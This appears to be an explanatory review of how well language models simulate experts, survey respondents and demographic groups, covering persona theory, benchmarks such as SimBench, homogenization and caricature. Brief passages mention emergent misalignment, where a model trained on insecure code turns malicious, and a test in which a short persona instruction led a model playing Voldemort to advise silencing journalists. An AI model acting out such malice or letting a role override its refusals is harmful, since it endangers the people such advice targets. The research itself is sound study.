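# How faithfully language models simulate experts when asked to play them

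## What it means for a model to simulate an expert

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, where each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. It learned from text written by many people, so users can ask it to write as one of them. Some ask for a physicist, a panel of economists, or a particular researcher by name, and many then treat the output as an easy substitute for asking the real person. People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, also use models this way to get ideas and criticism of their drafts.

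Whether a model is a good substitute for an expert depends on what the user wanted from the expert. That could be a correct answer, an accurate report of a particular person's opinion, or a fair picture of how members of a profession disagree. A model can provide any one of these without the others.

### How a model takes on a character

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model's output as the conditional probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is the probability of each candidate for the next token given the first n tokens. To generate text, the program draws a token from that distribution,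 appends it to the text and repeats. Developers call a model that has only been pre-trained a base model.

To predict text well, a model needs to represent the people in it as well as the grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs some representation of Obama. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring these makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict, which is presumably why models learn to do so in pre-training.

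A base model works as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript in which a helpful assistant answers questions. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful, accurate replies and discourage harmful ones until the model answers as a helpful character by default. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant. So a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person or as a named person, usually goes to a model that already has a character.

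Two older accounts explain why such a prompt works. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails a test and a better-prepared student who passes it, so the failure does not show a limit of physics. Similarly, a model's failure under one prompt does not show that it would fail under another. In the same essay, janus argued that goals belong to the characters in the output (the "simulacra") and not to the model that generates them (the "simulator"), but warned against simply extending the point to knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues preferred to compare the model to an improvising actor. In their example, a user starts a game of twenty questions by telling the model to think of an object. The model does not commit to an object but generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user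 regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, a prompt to play an expert narrows the range of possible speakers without settling on one.

The current version of the idea is the persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, but the model still works by simulating a character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) observe in *Where is the Mind?* that the older picture made characters look like fleeting products of role-play and understated how much a stable character matters.

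Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and compared the internal activity during each. The activity varied most along an axis with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. They examined the base version of one model and found nearly the same axes of variation before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that internal directions for particular traits, extracted early in pre-training, still steer the finished model.

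A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its account explains results after the fact and could have explained the opposite results equally well. The best-known of these results is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to express malice in unrelated conversations. The persona explanation is that people who plant vulnerabilities tend to be malicious. The commenter argued that if nothing had happened, one could have said just as easily that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples inserted flaws for no apparent reason, which amateurs seldom do, and pointed to a cleaner case, in which training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as though it were the 19th century. The commenter admitted that the opposite result would be harder to explain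 in that case.

The author seems right about which way the evidence points, and the commenter seems right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence. A more practical gap for simulated experts is that the account gives a reason to expect a model to attempt the character, but no measure of how well it will do. Marks and colleagues themselves note that the model's own abilities limit the performance, so a simulated physicist can't do physics that the model can't do.

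### Expert labels, panels and replicas

"Simulating an expert" covers three requests that have little in common beyond the form of the prompt.

- An **expert label** is the shortest persona prompt, such as "you are an expert physicist". It carries no information about any real physicist.
- A **simulated panel** is a set of answers, each under a different persona prompt, that is meant to stand in for a group of respondents.
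- A **replica** starts from one person's own writings or interviews, which its builders put into the prompt or use for further training, and is supposed to answer as that person.

The requests differ in how much they pin down. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human text as a mixture over speakers. The probability of an utterance u in a context c is an average over all possible speakers z, each weighted by how well that speaker fits the context:

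p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

A short list of traits fits a huge number of possible speakers, and the model averages over all of them. Two runs with the same expert label may therefore produce two physicists who contradict each other, and neither run is a mistake, because both physicists fit the prompt. A long life story or samples of someone's own dialogue narrow the range of speakers much further.

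Post-training makes this harder. Kang and colleagues argue that it makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, so an assistant playing a role gives stereotyped and less varied replies. They compared seven open models before and after post-training, on five collections of conversations. The base versions assigned human replies about the same probability as their own output, while the post-trained versions assigned high probability to their own output and much lower probability to the human replies. This evidence bears only indirectly on experts, because the largest model had 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the conversations were online discussions, chatbot sessions and task dialogues. Still, it is a reason to expect homogenization, where simulated answers vary less than those of the real group. The effect is probably not uniform. *How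 Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute.

Another problem with expert labels is that they may change little besides the tone, because the default Assistant character is already something like a consultant. Lu and colleagues observed that models told to be a researcher, a debugger or a lawyer typically took on the role but still described themselves as an AI.

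A convincing voice also doesn't prove that a model is simulating an expert, since an answer that opens "speaking as a physicist" may contain only the default assistant's view. Berczi, Kim and colleagues built a test called *Personascope* (2026) to measure how deep a persona goes, and used it on several versions of GPT-4.1 playing Lord Voldemort. All of them introduced themselves as Voldemort. Asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given only example answers declined, as an ordinary assistant would, while the version given a two-sentence standing instruction offered advice in character. Models also differ in how fully they adopt a persona from such an instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35.

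### What can match

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are correct. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches what the simulated people say, choose or argue, whether or not they are right, so a faithful simulation of an economist who misjudged inflation should misjudge it too. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. The model may name France as the reigning champions, which is false but is what a well-informed person would have said in 2018.

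Fidelity itself comes in several forms. A simulation can match one person's opinions, or a group's spread of opinions, or the reasoning by which people reach them. Studies of ordinary survey respondents and laboratory participants show how weakly these hang together:

- *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models reproduce a group's spread of answers far better than they guess individuals' answers. They did best when the prompt asked for the whole distribution. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, this gave 0.011 to 0.023 in one domain, against 0.056 to 0.090 when the prompt asked for a single answer each time.
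- *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gave models more and more detail about each person. In one case the extra detail brought the predicted distribution closer to the real one while the share of individuals the model got right went down.
- *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that a simulation can reproduce the direction of an experiment's effect and still miss the distribution of answers. People's answers spread over a wide range, and the models' answers clustered on a few values.

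If the first of these results also holds for experts, asking a model once what percentage of economists hold each view on a question might work better than simulating a hundred economists.

Reasoning is the hardest aspect to score. Two economists can oppose the same tax for incompatible reasons, and a simulation may correctly predict that both oppose it while getting both of their arguments wrong. A model playing twenty questions can name an object that fits its earlier answers without having chosen it in advance, and it can just as easily produce a reason that fits a conclusion it has already given. Whether a role changes what the model internally treats as true is a separate question. A replica that only restates its subject's published arguments may be perfectly faithful but offer nothing new.

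### Ten experts and one claim

Scoring a simulation by how many experts it matches can favor one that shows no disagreement among them. Suppose seven of ten experts agree with a claim and three disagree. A simulation that answers "agree" for all ten matches 70% of them but shows no disagreement. Another simulation gives seven "agree" and three "disagree" answers, but assigns them to the experts at random. It gets the split right, but an expert who agrees gets "agree" with probability 0.7, and one who disagrees gets "disagree" with probability 0.3, so on average it matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

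| Simulation | Individuals matched | Split shown |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" for everyone | 70% | 10 to 0 |
| Right split, answers at random | 58% on average | 7 to 3 |
| Right split, one of the three dissenters placed correctly | 60% | 7 to 3 |
| Right split, two of the three dissenters placed correctly | 80% | 7 to 3 |

Scoring by individual match therefore rewards homogenization. The simulation that reproduces the group's split scores lower than the one that gives everyone the majority view, unless it correctly identifies at least two of the three dissenters. In general, if a share p of the group holds the majority view, the uniform simulation scores higher by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The gap is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the group splits 75 to 25, and it is zero only when the group is evenly divided or unanimous.

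Something similar happens with real data. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared a persona-prompted model with a baseline that ignores personas and predicts that each person will give the other participants' average answer to the same question. The baseline scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, though it had the advantage of using real answers to that question. The paper proposes a good remedy, which is to subtract each question's average from both the human and the simulated answers and test whether the model predicts how each person differs from it. The simulation that says "agree" ten times would get no credit on that test.

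### Baselines, human agreement and contamination

A simulated panel might score 70% on the ten experts even though the same model would say "agree" without any persona. In that case, the personas added nothing. Only a no-persona baseline, the same model's answer to the same question without a persona, can reveal this. The baseline matters most for expert labels because the Assistant is already close to a professional adviser. It needs to be rerun for each model because post-training shifts some persona effects more than others.

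The score also needs to be compared with how often real experts agree with each other. Experts disagree, so a simulation shouldn't have to match each of them as though they all held the same view. The ten experts form 45 pairs, and 24 of those pairs share an answer, so the human agreement rate is about 53%. A simulated panel that only repeats the majority view scores 70%, which looks superhuman by comparison. The agreement rate indicates how hard the task is, but a score above it doesn't show that the simulation can tell one expert from another.

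The natural way to judge a replica of a person is to compare its accuracy with how consistently that person answers the same question twice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists this comparison among the ways researchers have validated simulated participants. The comparison can make a replica look more faithful than it is. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that "digital twins", replicas of ordinary people built from their survey answers, scored 0.717 on individual accuracy, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. Yet the twins' answers varied much less than people's did, and on new questions the correlation between twin and person averaged only about 0.20.

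A match may also result from contamination, where the experts' answers were in the training data and the model recalled them. A correct forecast may likewise be recall if the training data included news of the outcome. The clearest test uses answers that were still unpublished, or events that had not yet happened, when the training data ended. Recall is fine for looking up what an economist has already said, but it is not evidence of how that economist would answer a new question, which is usually the reason for building the simulation. Replicas are the most prone to contamination because the writings they depend on often contain the answers to the test.

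## Simulated members of the public in surveys and experiments

Most tests of simulated people simulate members of the public, because large surveys supply thousands of real answers for comparison. Researchers often call this method silicon sampling. Its record matters for simulated experts because researchers create them with the same models and similar prompts, usually with much less human data to check them against.

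### The first silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) turned the demographic details of real participants in American election surveys, such as age, race, party and political leaning, into short first-person descriptions. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue each description and treated the continuation as that person's answer. In aggregate, the simulated voters' choices followed those of the real ones. Human raters also could not reliably tell the words the simulated voters used to describe Democrats and Republicans from those real people used.

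In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated the participants in four classic experiments. They identified each participant by little more than a title and a surname. Because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the original experiments, the researchers changed the details of three of the four. In the first three experiments, larger models came closer to human behavior, and the largest reproduced the known findings. In the fourth, which asked for estimates of general-knowledge quantities, some models gave answers far too accurate to be human.

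Researchers found problems when they looked beyond averages. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to public opinion poll questions, on topics from abortion to automation, with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models' opinions matched the groups' poorly, even when the prompt told the model which group to answer for. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly.

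In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study. But the simulated ratings varied less than real ones, and often related differently to respondents' demographics. The same prompt also produced significantly different results when run three months apart.

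Homogenization also occurs in tasks that don't involve opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models in 45 configurations on a phonemic fluency task, in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Many produced a plausible average number of words, but none showed the full range of human variation, and pooling several models' output did not fix this.

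### SimBench

The early studies mostly tested one or two models on one kind of task, so their results are hard to compare. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) converted 20 datasets to a single multiple-choice format and ran 45 models on them. The human participants came from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask what people would do, for example in a risky gamble or a moral dilemma. Others ask people to describe themselves or their opinions, to judge something such as how funny a joke is, or to answer a factual question. For factual questions, the model has to predict people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

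The model receives a question and a description of a group, and predicts what share of the group chose each option. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases and covers all participants in each dataset. The other has 6,343 and covers narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

The score S compares the model's prediction with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

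P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is the uniform guess. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0.

Suppose 70% of people would flip the switch in a trolley problem and 30% would not. The uniform guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 82% is off by 12 points and scores 40, and so does a model that predicts 58%. A model that predicts 95% is off by 25 points and scores −25, even though it picked the right majority. (The benchmark actually divides by the average of TVD(P, U) over the whole dataset, because a question that splits people evenly would otherwise put a zero in the denominator.)

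The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed at about 34.5, and most of the 45 models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than assuming that people split evenly among the answers to every question. The worst of these were small models, such as OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which scored −21.36.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer models would probably score above its 40.80. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size. Across eight models, they correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge-heavy reasoning on which models have since improved a lot. More thinking time didn't help. With a budget of 4,000 tokens for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, at 39.46. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step deliberation is a bad match for people's quick judgments.

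Scores also depended heavily on the task. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices between actions. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and humor, even the best models often did worse than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues connect this to post-training, which may suppress views that a well-behaved assistant would not express.

They also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions post-training made the predictions worse. A further analysis separated two effects on the average score: a gain of 6.46 points, probably from better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points because the post-trained models spread their predictions less. The base models' predictions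 came from token probabilities, while the post-trained models wrote out percentages, so some of the difference may come from how the predictions were obtained. The pattern is still discouraging for simulated panels of experts, since people mostly want a panel for questions on which experts disagree.

### Good averages and the wrong groups

Knowing a person's demographics should help predict their answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested how well models use this information by giving four of them the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. It compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among other real people with similar demographics.

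On the US questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best language model matched it, and a simple statistical model fitted to the same demographics got 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got about 39% right, and every language model scored at least 11 points lower. They still scored lower than the table when near misses earned partial credit.

Like the baseline in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the table needs real answers to the question, which people who turn to simulation usually don't have. So the comparison doesn't show whether a model is useful for a question that no one has asked before. It does show that these models used demographic profiles less effectively than a very crude method did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, also did worse than the table.

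A newer study looked at what simulations get wrong about groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, divided World Values Survey respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They had models answer four questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others, and scored three things separately:

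- accuracy, or how close each simulated group's answers are to the real group's;
- adaptability, or whether the simulated groups differ from each other by about the right amount;
- structure, or whether the pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the simulation.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. So the simulated groups looked about right individually, but the differences between them were almost unrelated to the real differences. The high accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that gave every group the same overall average answer did at least as well in 157 of the 164 cases.

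da Silva and colleagues built on work by Boelaert and colleagues, who described a "machine bias" in which models vary too little between groups and favor different groups depending on the model and the topic. If that is right, users can't repair a simulation by finding its lean once and subtracting it. More training on survey data doesn't reliably help either. When da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models on Mexican survey answers, the models' average answers moved closer to the Mexican average, but their combined fidelity score for Mexico fell slightly.

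Studies disagree about whether models flatten the differences between groups or exaggerate them. Da Silva and colleagues found too little difference in 43 of the 52 cases that used models without the extra cultural training. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found too much, which is one form of caricature. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), also found too much difference, and its simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal. The studies' questions and measures differ, and both problems can occur together. If everybody in a simulated group gives the same answer, group membership explains nearly all the remaining variation, even when the groups' averages are close.

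### Wording, order and labels

People's answers to a poll also change somewhat with its wording, so a simulation should be judged on whether its answers change for the same reasons and by similar amounts.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* measured how often a model's answer about a respondent changed when the researchers altered something irrelevant in the prompt. They reversed the order of the answer options, or rewrote the demographic profile from a bulleted list into a sentence. For comparison, they ran the same prompt twice.

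| Share of answers that changed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt run twice, US survey | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Options reversed, US survey | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Profile rewritten as a sentence, US survey | about 9% | about 9% |
| Options reversed, World Values Survey | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Running the same prompt twice would therefore miss most of the instability. In earlier work on survey questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tended to favor the option labeled "A", and that their answers moved toward chance when the order of the options was randomized. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, used newer data to compare 18 models with a large US election survey and still found severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

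Models can also fail to react when they should. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 moral scenarios on which models were known to agree with people and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words. For instance, "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". A total of 374 people rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

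The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new ones. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, and 1.25 for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

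Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of text and not of meaning, which seems too strong as a claim about models in general. All four models are old, and failing to notice "shave" looks like a reading error that a current model would probably not make. The results are more convincing as a lesson about testing, because a correlation of 0.97 on familiar scenarios did not predict how the models would do on slightly unfamiliar ones.

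### Asking for the distribution

Some of these errors come from making a model answer as one person at a time. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy. A model that gives each simulated person the most likely answer will report 100% support, even if it simulates a thousand people with that profile. A model that states probabilities instead can report 60%.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, compared asking a model for the distribution of answers with repeatedly simulating individuals, using 84 US policy questions and a small model, GPT-4o-mini. Asking for the distribution was consistently more accurate and much cheaper. Its errors also varied more predictably between questions and demographic groups, so a user could better guess in advance where the model would go wrong.

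*When Synthetic Users Fail* found that asking for probabilities instead of single answers helped even more on its World Values Survey questions. The distance between the real and simulated distributions was between 0.23 and 0.38 when models gave single answers, and about 0.04 to 0.05 when the three models that handled the probability format best used it. The smaller models had trouble with the format, with Llama-3.1-8B failing to return a usable distribution 85% of the time on this survey and Claude Haiku 4.5 failing 40% of the time. A researcher who dropped these failures would be left with an odd sample.

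The SimBench score of 40.80 already comes from asking for the distribution, which is the better of the two methods. Some uses do need simulated individuals, because separate distributions for two questions don't show whether the same people hold both views, and a percentage doesn't include the reasons behind an answer.

### Predicting experiments

Simulations look much better at predicting experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' average answers. The difference is the treatment effect. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predicted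 effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. The correlation between predicted and measured effects stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so having seen the results in training can't be the main explanation. In a second set of studies, made up of 15 megastudies that each tested many treatments, the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

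Models that misjudge people's opinions can still predict what changes them, probably in part because subtracting one condition's result from the other's removes constant errors. If a simulated public is ten points too favorable to a policy in both conditions, the difference between the conditions is unaffected.

The predicted effects were systematically too large, though, and a high correlation can hide this. If the real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect. Several mechanisms could inflate the effects, and the evidence for each is indirect:

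- If simulated people tend to give the likeliest answer, a small change in opinion can flip many of them together. In the extreme case, a text that moves real support from 48% to 52% would move simulated support from 0% to 100%.
- Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If the simulated answers vary half as much as real ones, the standardized effect doubles even when the raw difference is right.
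- Simulated participants process the whole text, while real ones skim.
- Journals favor large effects, so the studies that models learned from overstate how easily people change their minds.

The first two mechanisms are consequences of homogenization, which makes them the likeliest, given how often it turns up elsewhere.

Overestimates matter much more when researchers are deciding whether a treatment works at all than when they are only ranking treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a larger test by Cui and colleagues, who simulated 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Adding simulated participants can make this worse, because with enough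 of them even a tiny bias in the model becomes statistically significant.

### The case for simulation, and correcting it with real people

Defenders of simulation can fairly point out that polls of real people have problems too. Fewer people respond each year, long questionnaires tire respondents, and a small town usually can't afford a poll. In a Stanford (2025) news article, Jacy Reese Anthis, the lead author of a position paper in favor of simulation, argued that rough methods had already produced promising results and that another year of work could improve them substantially. The experiment predictions are the best evidence for this view, because they remain accurate on unpublished studies and match human forecasters. Researchers can also use simulation without replacing human participants, for example by simulating a planned study to find a confusing question or choose among twenty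 messages before running it on people.

Results for opinion polling have been worse in the year since then. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a 2025 test by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, in which models missed the real figures on approval of Donald Trump and on party preference by 4 to 23 points. For Black respondents, the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the company later tried to build the strongest version it could, which recovered the overall partisan split on a few prominent political questions but failed on nearly everything else. Verasight's business is surveying real people, so it has an interest in this result, but Pew reached a similar conclusion in 2026.

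Verasight advises treating simulated samples as predictions rather than measurements. Recht (2026) makes a related distinction in *Frontiers in Making up People* between election forecasts and attitude polls. A forecast can use any model that works, because the votes will eventually show whether it was right. No vote follows an attitude poll, so a simulated one can only be checked by asking real people.

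Harding and colleagues argue that if researchers must collect human data to validate a simulation, they could simply use the human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* answers this objection well by proposing that researchers use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Under stated assumptions, this correction offers a guarantee against bias. The usual practice of showing that a model matches people in one study and then trusting it in a related one offers no such guarantee.

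In its simplest form, the researcher simulates a large number N of people and surveys a small number n of real ones. The researcher also simulates those same n people, which shows how far off the simulation is on average, and adds the difference back:

corrected average = (average of N simulated answers) + (average of real minus simulated answers for the n people)

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. In a random sample of 400 real people, 58% support it, while simulating those same 400 people gives 68%. The simulation is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70% minus 10 points, or 60%. However biased the model is, the corrected estimate will be right on average if the 400 are a random sample of the population of interest, the simulation treats both groups alike, and nobody tuned the prompt on the 400 answers. If the real sample is skewed because some kinds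 of people don't answer surveys, the corrected estimate will be skewed too.

The simulation may not make the estimate more precise. If it gets 60% of the 400 individuals right, for example, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 400 real answers alone, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation. A better version of the correction gives the simulated answers less weight when they predict individuals badly. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human sample alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals.

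| Correlation between real and simulated answers | 400 real people are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |

The digital twins in *Mind the Gaps* reached a correlation of about 0.20 on new questions. At that level, the simulated sample would be worth only 17 extra people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* also warns that the gains may be modest when behavior varies a lot. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* takes a similar approach to experiments, treating model predictions as extra measurements alongside the human data.

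Even a few extra respondents could be worth having in a survey of experts, who are scarce and whose time is expensive. But the correction only applies to quantities such as averages and treatment effects. It doesn't identify which simulated answers are wrong, so it doesn't help someone who wants one simulated person's opinion of a draft.

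## Caricatured groups and simulations of individual people

Multiple-choice surveys don't show whether a model would write caricatured answers. A model simulating a nonbinary person might choose a plausible option in a poll about computers, but write a comment about computers that is mostly about being nonbinary. People who simulate experts usually want written answers, so they need a way to detect this.

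### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as text that differs recognizably from what the model writes without a persona and exaggerates the persona's characteristic traits at the expense of the topic. The paper calls the first condition individuation. Individuation alone isn't a fault, because members of different groups often have different opinions.

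Their test works as follows for a persona such as "nonbinary person" and a topic such as health:

1. Generate 100 texts from each of three prompts. One names the persona and the topic, one names the topic but only "a person", and one names the persona but no topic.
2. Train a classifier to tell the first set from the second, and try it on texts it has not seen. If its accuracy is about 50%, the persona made no detectable difference and the text can't be a caricature.
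3. Find the words that best separate the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts, and convert them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average for the persona words minus the average for the topic words gives an axis from topic to persona.
4. Measure how closely each set of texts aligns with that axis, and rescale the result:

exaggeration = (s(both) − s(topic only)) / (s(persona only) − s(topic only))

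Here s is the average similarity to the axis. The score is 0 if the simulation is as much about the topic as an unspecified person's text, and 1 if it is as much about the persona as a text with no topic. For example, if the similarities are −0.2 for the topic-only texts, 0.3 for the persona-only texts and 0.1 for the simulation, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4 with 15 personas, in simulated forum posts and interviews. Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores in the forum posts. The list for the interviews was similar, with 80-year-olds in place of Black people. Men and women scored low. Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, and health, education, and philosophy and religion were among the worst. More specific versions of the same topics produced less, presumably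 because they gave the model something else to write about. This suggests that asking about a particular claim or proposal, rather than a whole field, would be an easy way to reduce caricature in simulated experts too.

The test's main attraction is that it requires no human data. But because it compares the model only with itself, it can't determine whether real nonbinary people would also have mentioned their identity. It can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women gave answers containing gender stereotypes, such as one praising a new vacuum cleaner when given no topic, yet women scored among the least caricatured personas.

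### Groups as outsiders describe them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers gave the models the same identities and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to those of outsiders imagining the group.

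On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in American society, each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of six similarity measures and four models. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, which together gave 48 comparisons per identity, the counts were 15, 27 and 32 for the same three groups, in the same order. One model, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, began with "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances".

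Wang and colleagues attribute this to online text, which seldom states its author's identity. When a text does mention that somebody is blind or White, the writer is often someone else. A model asked to write as "a blind person" therefore draws on what others write about blind people. In line with this, replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers toward those of real Black men, though it helped less for White men and women. But when models judged whether a message was toxic, the identity they were given hardly changed their answers, and the researchers found no lean toward outsiders' views.

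They argue that newer models won't easily fix the problem, because it comes from the training text. The explanation is plausible, but the four models date from 2023 and two of them had only 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The problem may also affect experts less than these groups, since physicists write a great deal of physics under their own names. The label "physicist" could still lead a model to imitate the way popular journalism portrays physicists more than the way physicists write in technical papers.

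Another of their results bears on using personas for brainstorming. Demographic identities were never necessary to get the widest range of answers from a model. In three of the four models, random everyday personas, each a few sentences about somebody's pets, meals and so on, gave the widest range.

### Inference, recall or stereotype

A language model could guess a Republican's view on abortion by weighing each characteristic in the profile about as much as it matters among real people, by recalling published poll results, or by applying a stereotype of Republicans. Shor and colleagues tried to distinguish these by fitting the same statistical model to real and simulated answers on 30 policy questions and comparing how much weight each characteristic received. The simulated answers relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that the language models used the other characteristics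 correctly.

Caricaturing groups produces errors that partly cancel in the total, so a user who checked only the overall percentages would see little of the problem. GPT-3.5's estimates of support for each policy missed by 10 points on average for the whole sample, but by 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. On a single left–right scale, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones in 26 of 27 models.

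Shor and colleagues also conclude that models fail badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 don't really support that, since the average error for Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly lower than for Republicans in general. The errors seem to come from party, and rarity may add little. The models could also be recalling information from training, because Shor and colleagues deliberately chose a 2021 survey, old enough for every model's training data to cover the period.

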